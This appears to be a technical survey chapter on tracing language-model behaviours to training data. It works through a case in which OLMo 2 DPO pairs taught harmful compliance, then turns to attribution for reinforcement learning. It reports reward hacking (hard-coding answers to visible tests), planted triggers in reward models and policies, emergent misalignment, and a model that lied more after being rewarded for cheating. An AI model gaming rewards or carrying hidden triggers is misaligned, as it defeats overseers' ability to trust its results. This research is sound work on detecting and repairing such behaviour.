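Relabelling keeps the example but corrects or reverses its label. In preference data, the investigator can swap the accepted and rejected responses. At the start of DPO, the swap exactly reverses the pair's gradient. To a first approximation, it therefore has twice the effect of removing the pair, and detecting that effect takes a quarter as many runs.

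Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the response. If $z'$ is the new version of example $z$, the linear approximation gives

$$\text{change in } f \approx \frac{I_f(z') - I_f(z)}{N}.$$

Removing $z$ gives only the second term. A change after rewriting may therefore come entirely from the new response.

Luo and colleagues compared these interventions on the same examples, using abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, as the behaviour. They scored the 64,000 examples with EK-FAC, using the log-probability of abstaining answers to 300 questions as the target. They selected the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, which should support abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, which should oppose it. In separate runs, they deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses with short statements declining to answer or agreeing to comply. They did the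 same with random sets and kept the data in the same order throughout.

Deleting or doubling the suspect examples didn't reliably have more effect than doing the same to random examples. Some effects went in the wrong direction, and neither larger sets nor different weights produced a consistent trend. This agrees with the OLMo 3 results, where removing examples mostly failed to change the model's habits. Rewriting the responses had much larger effects, which depended on which examples were chosen. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after it was retrained on responses rewritten as refusals to answer.

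| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, rewriting the selected examples raised abstention at least 4 points more than rewriting random ones. Only rewriting the lowest-scoring examples in Gemma had an effect close to the control's. The models also became somewhat more likely to decline questions they could have answered.

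Luo and colleagues conclude that the examples influenced behaviour in a way that reweighting did not reveal. This is true of the prompts, but the experiment provides little evidence about the original responses. Deleting those responses made little difference, so most of the effect of rewriting must have come from the new ones. The selected prompts resembled the test questions, which probably made the new responses more effective. Many of these prompts were about things the model could not know, such as the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and a model that learns to decline such questions will probably decline similar ones. An investigator can use this result to correct a behaviour, but still needs the removal test to find out what caused it. Luo and colleagues used only one order of the data, so they may have missed small effects of deletion.

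The results for refusing harmful requests showed a similar contrast, but the gains over random selection were less consistent. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 84.1% for safety. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, while deleting random examples lowered it more, to 80.6%. Replacing responses with compliant ones lowered it to 41.6% for the selected examples and 63.1% for random ones. But on a second test of harmful requests, replacing the responses in selected and random examples gave almost the same scores, 33.4% and 34.6%.

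### The linear datamodeling score

How far can an investigator trust a ranking before testing it? Researchers often judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. They draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, and train a model on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its members' influence scores $\tau_i$. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted values:

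$$\text{LDS} = \rho_{\text{rank}}\left(\left\{f(\theta(S_j))\right\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \left\{\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\right\}_{j=1}^{m}\right).$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the retrained models in exactly the right order. Park and colleagues estimate that calculating the score requires training 100 to 500 models, which rules it out for large models.

Run-to-run variation also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define $\lambda$ as the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. With $R$ runs per subset, an ordinary correlation is divided by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. They measured $\lambda = 3.43$ for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the classifier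 and 0.85 on GPT-2. With five, it would score about 0.77 and 0.96. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. The corrected score matched the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The LDS has other limitations that more runs cannot fix. It depends only on rank order, so a method that underestimates every effect tenfold gets the same score as one that estimates them correctly. It also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that training sets can affect a model in different ways and still give identical individual scores, and the LDS cannot distinguish such sets. Random subsets also rarely resemble the removal of a chosen group. Suppose 20 near-copies each suffice for a behaviour, and each subset contains half the data. A subset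 lacks all 20 about once in a million draws, so the evaluation will almost certainly not include a case where the behaviour disappears.

### Recovering planted examples

Planting examples in the training data and checking whether an attribution method ranks them highly takes less compute than repeated retraining. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, includes a set of synthetic facts for this purpose, because retraining a large model hundreds of times is impractical. Such tests assume that the planted examples are the ones responsible for the behaviour. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) warns that tests tied to one application measure only part of a method's quality.

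DATE-LM combines three of these applications: choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simple alternatives often did as well. When Jiao and colleagues chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples to improve a model's general knowledge, the gradient method LESS gave 60.0% accuracy, while three random selections gave between 59.4% and 60.9%.

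Ranking examples by the similarity of their activations in the eight-billion-parameter model identified the planted unsafe conversations almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.989. After the researchers added about 100 polite refusals of similar requests, this score fell to 0.585, and the score for LESS fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score for a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text barely changed. The attribution methods' scores fell because they had partly been detecting the style of the conversations.

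Jiao and colleagues used held-out examples from the same unsafe collections as the target. In a side experiment on a smaller model, they instead used harmful responses that the model itself had written, and every gradient method did no better than chance on two of the three collections. This is a serious limitation because an investigator usually has only the model's own responses.

A method can also be good at finding planted examples but less effective at choosing which examples to remove to change the model's behaviour. In the test of facts, some training examples stated falsehoods, such as that an Italian cheese came from Canada. The researchers selected questions to which the eight-billion-parameter model always gave the planted false answer. Activation similarity and gradient similarity found the planted examples about equally well. When the researchers removed the ten top-ranked examples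 for each altered name and retrained the model, it still gave the false answer to 20.2% of the questions with activation similarity's rankings and 1.0% with gradient similarity's. On an older benchmark, keyword search was best at finding supporting documents, but there too, removing LESS's choices lowered the model's accuracy more.

The retraining results call for caution because Jiao and colleagues sampled responses repeatedly but did not repeat the training, and they did not compare the results with removing random examples. They also used questions that a particular model always answered falsely, so some of the improvement might occur in any retrained model. In one test of unsafe data, removing 30 suspects raised the rate of severe answers from 60% to 74%, which suggests considerable noise.

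### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Fine-tuning small adapters instead of the whole model takes less compute per run, so the investigator can use more seeds. But an adapter can change the model in fewer ways, so it may not learn the behaviour. The investigator should first check that an adapter trained on all the data reproduces the behaviour at a similar rate.

Training on a sample of the data changes how the examples interact. A 10% sample contains on average two of 20 near-copies, so removing those two may end a behaviour that would persist in the full run, where the other 18 would remain. If the investigator keeps all the suspects and samples only the other data, the suspects' share of the training data rises nearly tenfold, and they may seem more influential than they were in the full run.

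Researchers can also repeat only the end of a long training stage. Jiao and colleagues trained for 200 steps from a saved pretraining checkpoint, and average accuracy varied by no more than 0.1 points between seeds. With so little variation, researchers can detect small effects, but this method cannot undo anything the model learned before the checkpoint.

Smaller models are useful for ranking training examples. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently across sizes. Luo and colleagues found less agreement. The one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples, but the small model's ranking was usually better than random selection for choosing which examples to rewrite for the larger models. A small model cannot replace the final test on the large model when the behaviour depends on scale, as emergent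 misalignment does.

Unlearning avoids repeating the training stage. The investigator takes the finished model and either trains it briefly to perform worse on the suspect examples or continues training it on everything else. Training it to perform worse can damage related abilities and so reduce the behaviour even if the suspects did not cause it, so this method needs a control that unlearns random examples. Continued training can leave the behaviour in place even if the suspects did cause it, as happened in the two-parameter model, where continued training without the B examples left $f$ unchanged.

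## A worked case of harmful compliance traced in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri used removal, random controls and label swapping to investigate harmful compliance in OLMo 2. They repeated DPO on the seven-billion-parameter model about 40 times, each time with a different change to its 378,341 preference pairs. Nobody had planted a fault in those pairs. Walsh and colleagues had collected the responses from OLMo 2's SFT checkpoints and from outside models such as Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Yi, and GPT-4o had graded them.

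### Finding behaviours by clustering

An investigator can look for unexpected behaviours by comparing how the model changed with what the data rewards. Xiao and Aranguri took a few hundred random preference pairs and a few hundred random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They computed a behaviour-change vector for each prompt $i$ and a datapoint vector for each pair $j$, and put the cosines between them in a matrix:

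$$S_{ij} = \cos\left(v_{\text{behaviour}}^{(i)},\, v_d^{(j)}\right).$$

They then reordered the rows of the matrix with Ward's method, which starts with each row in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. They reordered the columns the same way. A block of high values means that the model's responses to a group of prompts changed in the direction that a group of pairs rewards. A person reads the prompts and pairs in the block to identify the behaviour.

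In one block, prompts with longer answers were linked to pairs that rewarded bold headings. Another concerned greetings, and a separate test confirmed that the average reply to a greeting had grown from about 20 tokens to 34. A third contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered, along with pairs that rewarded compliance with such requests. Another group of pairs had negative similarity to the same prompts because their accepted responses were refusals. Xiao and Aranguri found similar blocks when they repeated the analysis on other random samples.

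The preprint credits this search with discovering the behaviour, but Xiao and Aranguri later wrote on the website of Goodfire, an interpretability company, that they had first noticed it in LMSYS prompts that ended with a bracketed instruction. They do not claim that clustering alone would have identified it. The block mixed such prompts with ordinary harmful requests, so clustering could have alerted an investigator to harmful compliance, but a person would still have had to notice that a harmless instruction triggered it.

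Small samples also limit the search to common causes. Five faulty pairs in a sample of 500 would suggest nearly 3,800 in the full dataset. If only 20 pairs were responsible, a sample of 500 would have less than a 3% chance of containing any of them.

In a follow-up, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), including Aranguri, searched the whole preference dataset before training. They grouped sparse autoencoder features and tested which groups the labels favoured in which parts of the data. Their predictions for features of the responses explained 90% of the variation in what changed after DPO, and predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. One cluster, described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The accepted responses contained the scene and the rejected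 ones were refusals. After DPO the model wrote such stories eagerly, a behaviour that developers would be unlikely to think of testing for in advance.

### Building and checking the behaviour vector

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the data using a probe, which is the average behaviour-change vector of the 150 prompts that isolate the harmful compliance. To find those prompts, they added one to three of 12 harmless instructions to each of 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled 100 responses to every request from both checkpoints, with and without the instructions.

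They checked the probe by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Adding twice the probe to layer 20 of the SFT model raised harmful compliance from 0% to 29% on the 120 test prompts. Compliance hardly changed on the same requests without the added instruction. A vector for harmfulness in general should have affected both sets of prompts, so the probe represents something closer to the behaviour itself.

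Steering cannot show which training pairs produced that behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri also chose the layer by steering on the same 120 prompts they later used to judge the retrained models. This may have given the probe a slight advantage over the other ranking methods.

### The highest-ranked pairs

In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. The prompts are requests for crude comedy, sexually explicit stories and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. None is a request for dangerous information. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response is the refusal. One of these prompts was for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme, and GPT-4o had preferred the refusal. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply with and to refuse fairly similar requests.

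Xiao and Aranguri describe the top-ranked pairs as mislabelled. Most developers would probably agree about explicit material involving a real person, but many would want their model to write the mocking poem. Whether a pair is mislabelled, and so whether to reverse its label, depends partly on the developer's policy.

The scores form a rough bell curve around zero, so no obvious point separated the faulty pairs from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri tried three cut-offs.

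### Removing and swapping pairs

For each ranking method, they removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. In separate runs, they kept the pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on the 120 test prompts. For a model retrained on the original data, 7.63% of responses were harmful.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
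|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| LLM judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Each of the nine models trained with suspect pairs removed complied less often than any of the three trained with randomly chosen pairs removed. This is good evidence that the suspect pairs contributed to the behaviour. Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest reduced the compliance rate by 63% from the baseline, or by 57% compared with random removal.

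The study provides little evidence about which ranking is best. Its intervals, between ± 0.2 and ± 0.5 points, leave out variation between training runs, and each cell appears to come from a single run. The rates for the baseline and the three random removals, which give a rough estimate of that variation, have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two runs could easily differ by a point by chance. The gap of 3.8 points between the probe and random removal at 30,000 pairs is far too large to be explained by chance. The gap between the probe and the LLM judge is only 0.75 points, and confirming a difference that small would take about 14 runs of each.

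Removing 12,000 pairs chosen by LESS reduced harmful compliance more than removing 30,000. The larger set contains the smaller, so removing the other 18,000 pairs apparently brought much of the behaviour back. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes less reliable for pairs unlike the target, while similarity of activations stays more reliable. The extra pairs may also have included many that discouraged compliance. Xiao and Aranguri ran LESS with adapters trained on 5% of the data, so its gradients came from a different training run from the one under investigation. The claim that activations work better at large scale depends heavily on the 30,000-pair result, because LESS matched or beat the probe when fewer pairs were removed.

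Swapping the labels on the probe's top 30,000 pairs gave the lowest rate in the table, 78% below the baseline. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%. Each reversed pair cancels the effect of a similar pair that kept its original label, so reversing 8% of the labels at random weakens most of what the model learns from DPO. The rate after the probe's swap was 67% lower than after the random swap.

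The result for 12,000 swaps is harder to explain. Swapping should have about twice the effect of removal, yet swapping these pairs left the rate at 6.33%, while removing them had lowered it to 3.30%. Swapping randomly chosen pairs resulted in a lower rate than swapping these. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the training data needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to outweigh the rest, but swapping the same number of pairs chosen with LESS reduced the rate to 2.57%. An unusual training run is at least as plausible an explanation.

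### Effects on ability

DPO had raised OLMo 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 53.8% to 72.5%. It had also reduced refusals of safe requests on XSTest from 14.4% to 6.8%. A good repair would keep both improvements.

| Data used for DPO | GSM8K accuracy | Following instructions (IFEval) | Refusals of safe requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| Probe's top 30,000 removed | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
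| 30,000 random pairs removed | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
| Probe's top 30,000 swapped | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs swapped | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |

Removing the pairs had little effect on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping their labels lowered the GSM8K score by about four points, but swapping the labels of random pairs lowered it by the same amount, so the loss came from reversing labels, not the choice of pairs. Xiao and Aranguri swapped all 30,000 pairs without checking which were wrong, and many of the pairs probably had nothing to do with harmful requests.

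*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tested a more selective repair on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. An arbitrator checked the pairs the method flagged. The experimenters then reversed the preference in 2,890 pairs confirmed as errors and deleted 974 pairs in which both responses were bad. Of the four versions of the data tested, this one gave the most accurate preference predictions on the full test sets. But the gain over the uncleaned data was only about half a percentage point, and deleting every pair with an extreme score achieved most of it without an arbitrator. The experiment measured agreement with preference labels, so it does not show how selective swapping would affect harmful compliance.

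### The cost of ranking the pairs

The probe cost $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the LLM judge, but the $30 does not include building the probe. To select the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 3.2 million responses and had GPT-5-mini rate them. Ranking the dataset with the LLM judge took about 757,000 ratings, two for each pair. At the same price per rating, rating the 3.2 million responses would cost about $2,100, or less if the responses were shorter.

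LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it has this expense too. The LLM judge may therefore cost least overall for a single behaviour that is easy to describe. An investigator could make the probe cheaper by screening each request with a few responses before sampling a hundred.

### Removing whole source models

Twenty models supplied the responses, so Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether some were worse than others. For each model, they calculated the share of its accepted responses that appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. The average for the whole dataset is 0.8%, and InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share under the probe's ranking, at 1.87%. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four worst models.

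| Ranking used to choose four sources | Accepted responses from those sources | Harmful responses after retraining | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99,004 | 2.33% | 72.1% |
| Closest of the 150 separate vectors | 92,622 | 1.17% | 74.2% |
| LLM judge | 32,099 | 3.03% | 72.9% |
| LESS | 49,159 | 3.28% | 70.3% |

The lowest rate in the study, 1.17%, came from a variant that scores a pair by its highest similarity to any one of the 150 vectors instead of their average. Its four sources were two InternLM models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B. Mathematics performance did not drop, but the evidence that these sources caused the harmful compliance is weaker than it looks.

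The four sources supplied the accepted response in a quarter of all pairs. If the 20 sources supplied rejected responses about equally often, removing the four took out around 40% of the dataset. No control run removed a similar number of random pairs. Since harmful compliance rose gradually during DPO, training on 40% less data might reduce it regardless of which pairs were missing. Retraining without four randomly chosen sources would test this.

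The rankings also differed on the sources. The LLM judge and the probe selected four sources each, with no overlap, yet removing either set cut the rate by more than half. The variant that chose the most effective sources did poorly at choosing individual pairs, and removing 30,000 of them left a rate of 4.52%. Most of the sources may simply have contained faulty pairs.

### Why this behaviour was traceable

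The SFT model almost never complied with harmful requests, so the search could begin with one training stage whose data was public. That stage contained many faulty pairs, but each could be recognised on its own. A pair that prefers compliance over refusal pushes the model towards compliance, and both an LLM judge and a probe can detect this. Removing only the 3,000 pairs the judge ranked highest, less than 1% of the data, cut the behaviour by more than half. Removing any single pair would have had little effect, but adding up individual scores still worked because all the faulty pairs pushed in the same direction.

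It is less clear how the harmless instruction contributes. No pair contained a statement that a word limit makes a harmful request acceptable. The model may have learned the connection because many of the complying pairs contained detailed instructions, but some refusing pairs did too. An investigator could test this by removing only the faulty pairs that have formatting instructions, then checking whether the model still responds differently to requests with and without such instructions.

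Some of the behaviour also survived every intervention. Faulty pairs further down the ranking may explain part of the remainder. Another part may come from the general reduction in refusals that DPO was supposed to achieve, in which case removing the behaviour completely would make the model refuse more safe requests.

Xiao and Aranguri carried out the full test on one behaviour in one model. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 shows the same behaviour more strongly, at 25%. In OLMo 3, DPO raised compliance with a set of harmful role-play requests from 39.3% to 70.0%. They did not retrain either of these models without the suspected training examples.

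Other work suggests that preference data often weakens refusals. Bhalla and colleagues found this in four Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They traced part of the effect to OLMo 3 preference pairs that rewarded compliance, according to the Allen Institute's own account of the work (Ai2, 2026). In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values became stronger during OLMo 3's SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict changes in the model's values fairly well from the activations of the preference pairs (rank correlation 0.74).

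Bhalla and colleagues repaired refusals more consistently with reward shaping than by removing data. Reward shaping keeps the examples but subtracts a penalty from the reward according to how strongly a response shows an unwanted trait. Removing data can only stop the model from learning compliance from it, while a large enough penalty can make the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO.

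Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent four other behaviours found in the same data: flattering answers to physics questions, invented web links on sensitive topics, objectionable fan fiction and the ability to recognise benchmark questions. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. They removed the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. The SFT data contained a much larger group of such stories, so the model had probably learned to write them before DPO.

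## Tracing behaviour learned through reinforcement learning

The preference pairs in the OLMo 2 case existed before training began, so Xiao and Aranguri could score and remove them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses while it trains. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each prompt $x$. It turns their rewards $R_i$ into advantages, which measure how much better each response did than the others in its group:

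$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad \text{push from } y_i \;\propto\; \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

If one of four responses earns a reward of 8 and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A reward of 1 instead of 8 would give the same advantages. If all four earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect at that step.

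Unlike an SFT example, which always makes its own text more likely, a response with a negative advantage makes its text less likely. A refusal that earned a low reward can therefore contribute to harmful compliance. Removing a response is also harder than removing an SFT example. Without the rewarded response, the group above has three equal rewards, so recalculating the advantages would set them to zero and remove the effect of the other three responses too. The investigator can avoid this by setting the removed response's weight to zero and keeping the original advantages. Either way, the removal also changes the responses the model generates later in training.

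### Reward, prompts or starting model

A response is only the immediate cause of what the model learned from it. A prompt and the model's earlier training led it to write the response, and the reward reinforced it. The investigator should therefore find out whether the prompt, the earlier training or the reward caused the behaviour before scoring individual responses.

To trace a model's mentions of goblins, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and checked which scored higher under each reward. The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison needs only logged responses and rewards, but it can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the surrounding style, since playful responses may score well for their style and also mention goblins. Replacing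 "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the response would separate the two effects.

If the reward comes from a trained reward model, the cause of a behaviour may lie in that model's data. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted data that taught a reward model to favour certain responses when a document contained a trigger. On two datasets, it measured this bias at 0.48 and 0.53 in the reward model, but only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the language model trained with the reward. A weak habit in a language model may therefore come from a strong, easily detected bias in the reward model. That bias can also come from pretraining rather than the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different preferences even when trained on the same preference data. More data narrowed the gap, but the base model could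 still have a substantial effect.

The starting model matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding incorrect answers caused emergent misalignment, more so in models trained only to be helpful than in safety-trained ones. An investigator can test the starting model's role directly by borrowing a design from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), which used SFT to raise or lower the probability of a behaviour before applying the same reinforcement learning.

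Some changes in behaviour occur regardless of what the training rewards. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), one model lied more after training that rewarded it for cheating on tasks, but it also lied more after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Without the bug-fixing run, the experimenters could have attributed the increase in lying to the rewards given for cheating.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep |
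|---|---|---|
| Reward | Use a neutral reward | Starting model and prompts |
| Prompts | Replace the suspect prompts | Starting model and reward |
| Earlier training | Raise or lower the behaviour with SFT first | Prompts and reward |
| Reward model's data | Retrain the reward model without the suspect data | Starting model and prompts |

### Scoring responses within one round

Training alternates between collecting responses and updating the model on them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, treat each round as a small, fixed dataset. Their framework is for PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that estimates advantages with a second network. For each record $z_i$ collected in a round, they apply TracIn to that round's updates alone:

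$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, z_i \in \mathcal{B}_j} \nabla f(\theta_j)^\top \nabla J_{\text{PPO}}(z_i, \theta_j).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch at step $j$ and $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective PPO maximises. A positive score means the record raised the target. The target can be the log-probability of one action, which suits an investigator studying a particular behaviour, or an estimate of the total reward.

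When Hu and colleagues looked for the training records that most reduced total reward, they found that these records tended to have wrong advantages. In a simple game of crossing a frozen lake, they estimated the true advantages by playing on from each position many times. Many of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so PPO had reinforced bad moves or discouraged good ones. An investigator who looks only for suspicious text would miss such errors.

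The most influential records also changed during training. In a driving simulation, the target behaviour was slowing down behind another car. At first, the top records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later they came from similar traffic situations, and near the end of training they showed little pattern. Scores from the final round can therefore miss the records that first established a behaviour.

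Hu and colleagues tested the scores by discarding harmful records before each update. On the simulated tasks, training with this filter matched the performance of standard training in 20–67% fewer rounds, while discarding random records made training worse. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to be less toxic, discarding about half of the responses cut the total running time to about a quarter. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) used a similar filter to improve reasoning. They kept responses whose gradients agreed with those of human-preferred solutions, and gave the highest-scoring responses more weight. Exact-match accuracy was 3 to 13 points higher than with PPO in all 15 of their main comparisons, though some of the gain may come from the information in the human-preferred solutions.

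Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, score prompts instead, by averaging the gradient over several responses to each. Writing new responses took about nine times as long as computing and applying their gradients, so the team reused responses from the starting model and corrected for how much the probabilities of those responses had changed. An investigator who has the original logs doesn't need this approximation, because they want to know what the model learned from the responses it wrote during training.

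These three studies used attribution to choose better training data, which is an easier task than tracing an unexplained behaviour. A filter can help as long as it discards more bad responses than good ones, even if it often misjudges individual responses. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

### Effects on later rounds

A single round can give the wrong sign. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found samples in a lunar-landing simulation that seemed harmful within their own round but improved the final policy. They define a sample's effect by removing one use of it and replaying the rest of training, with new data collected by the changed model. Their estimate extends the unrolling method described earlier. If $r_j$ is the change in the parameters after step $j$ of a later round, then

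$$r_j = (I - \eta H_j)\, r_{j-1} + B_j r_0, \qquad B_j = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla L(x)\, \nabla \log P(x)^\top.$$

The first term carries the parameter change through later updates, as in ordinary unrolling. The second accounts for the change in what the model writes. The product $\nabla \log P(x)^\top r_0$ estimates how much more likely response $x$ becomes when the parameters at the start of the round change by $r_0$. The vector $-\nabla L(x)$ is the direction in which $x$ moves the parameters, and $b$ is the batch size.

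Liu and colleagues compared these estimates with retraining on two simulated robots and obtained linear datamodeling scores of 0.192 and 0.218, compared with 0.055 and 0.138 for plain TracIn. Leaving out the second term barely changed the scores. Attribution would be much simpler if this held generally, but the test covered only two consecutive rounds. Their proof limits the effect of later sampling over many rounds only when the training steps shrink at a particular rate, and they say the effect need not always be small.

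Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task, is a likely exception. The model has to find a hack by chance before training can reinforce it, so one early response could matter a great deal. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as a chance to hard-code the answers to visible tests. They measured the training step at which half of the responses were hacks. Runs with more responses per prompt often reached that point earlier, as expected if discovery depends on chance. Repeated runs also varied so much that the median step for five runs differed from the median for five others with the same settings by 24% on average.

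Deng and colleagues built a simulator in which each prompt has a probability of producing a correct solution, a hack or something else. Every sampled outcome changes those probabilities for all prompts. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would start hacking. The predicted median start time was off by 11% on average.

The simulator also ranks each prompt by how strongly a hack reinforced on it spreads to the others. The three highest-ranked prompts had produced hard-coded answers or other shortcuts, although such clear hacks were rarer than ordinary mistakes. In real runs, prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orders. This supports the simulator's predictions about whole training runs but is only indirect evidence for its ranking of single prompts.

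### A planted behaviour with a known cause

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether gradient scores can find the responses that taught a model a particular behaviour. The test, BehaviorTrace, trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small instruction-tuned model, to write "QZXBT" when a prompt contains "frobnitz". Ten SFT examples, repeated over 200 steps, planted this meaningless association. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, and during the first 200 a random half of the responses could receive a bonus of 8 for containing "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the responses that received the bonus. After training with three seeds, the model wrote "QZXBT" on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts that didn't ask for it.

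Nautiyal tested the cause by retraining, but used an earlier version of the experiment that offered the bonus throughout training. Removing the responses that received the bonus lowered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other responses at random had no effect on any seed. This is fairly good evidence that the bonus mattered, but the 15-point drop represents only three test prompts. The first seed's model also already wrote the word on every prompt, so the control could not have shown an increase for that seed. Some of the randomly removed responses may have had zero advantage, in which case removing them would have changed nothing.

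In the main experiment, Nautiyal first scored whole training steps. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked responses had received the bonus. GAS is the normalised form of TracIn.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all steps | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| GAS | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| Gradient size, with no target | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Random choice from early steps that changed the model | 47.2 | 46.8 | 43.2 |

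GAS did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size and a method like TRAK did about as well as GAS, and choosing at random from the early steps did better than all three. The bonus made rewards differ within a group, and GRPO updates the model only on groups whose rewards differ. A large gradient was therefore evidence that the model had been trained, but not of what it had learned. Methods that score whole steps could not have done much better, because they give every response in a step the same score.

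Nautiyal then scored each response separately. The logs contained no text, so Nautiyal used new responses from the checkpoint at step 100 to test whether each score ranked responses with "QZXBT" above those without it. The model's average log-probability for the response, a measure of fluency, did at least as well as every gradient score tested on the same responses. By step 100, 82–93% of responses contained the word, so the model gave responses without it a low probability.

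After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

With a new set of responses from the seed 1 checkpoint, the GAS result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. The second result was outside the first result's confidence interval (0.548 to 0.700) because that interval covered only variation within one set of responses.

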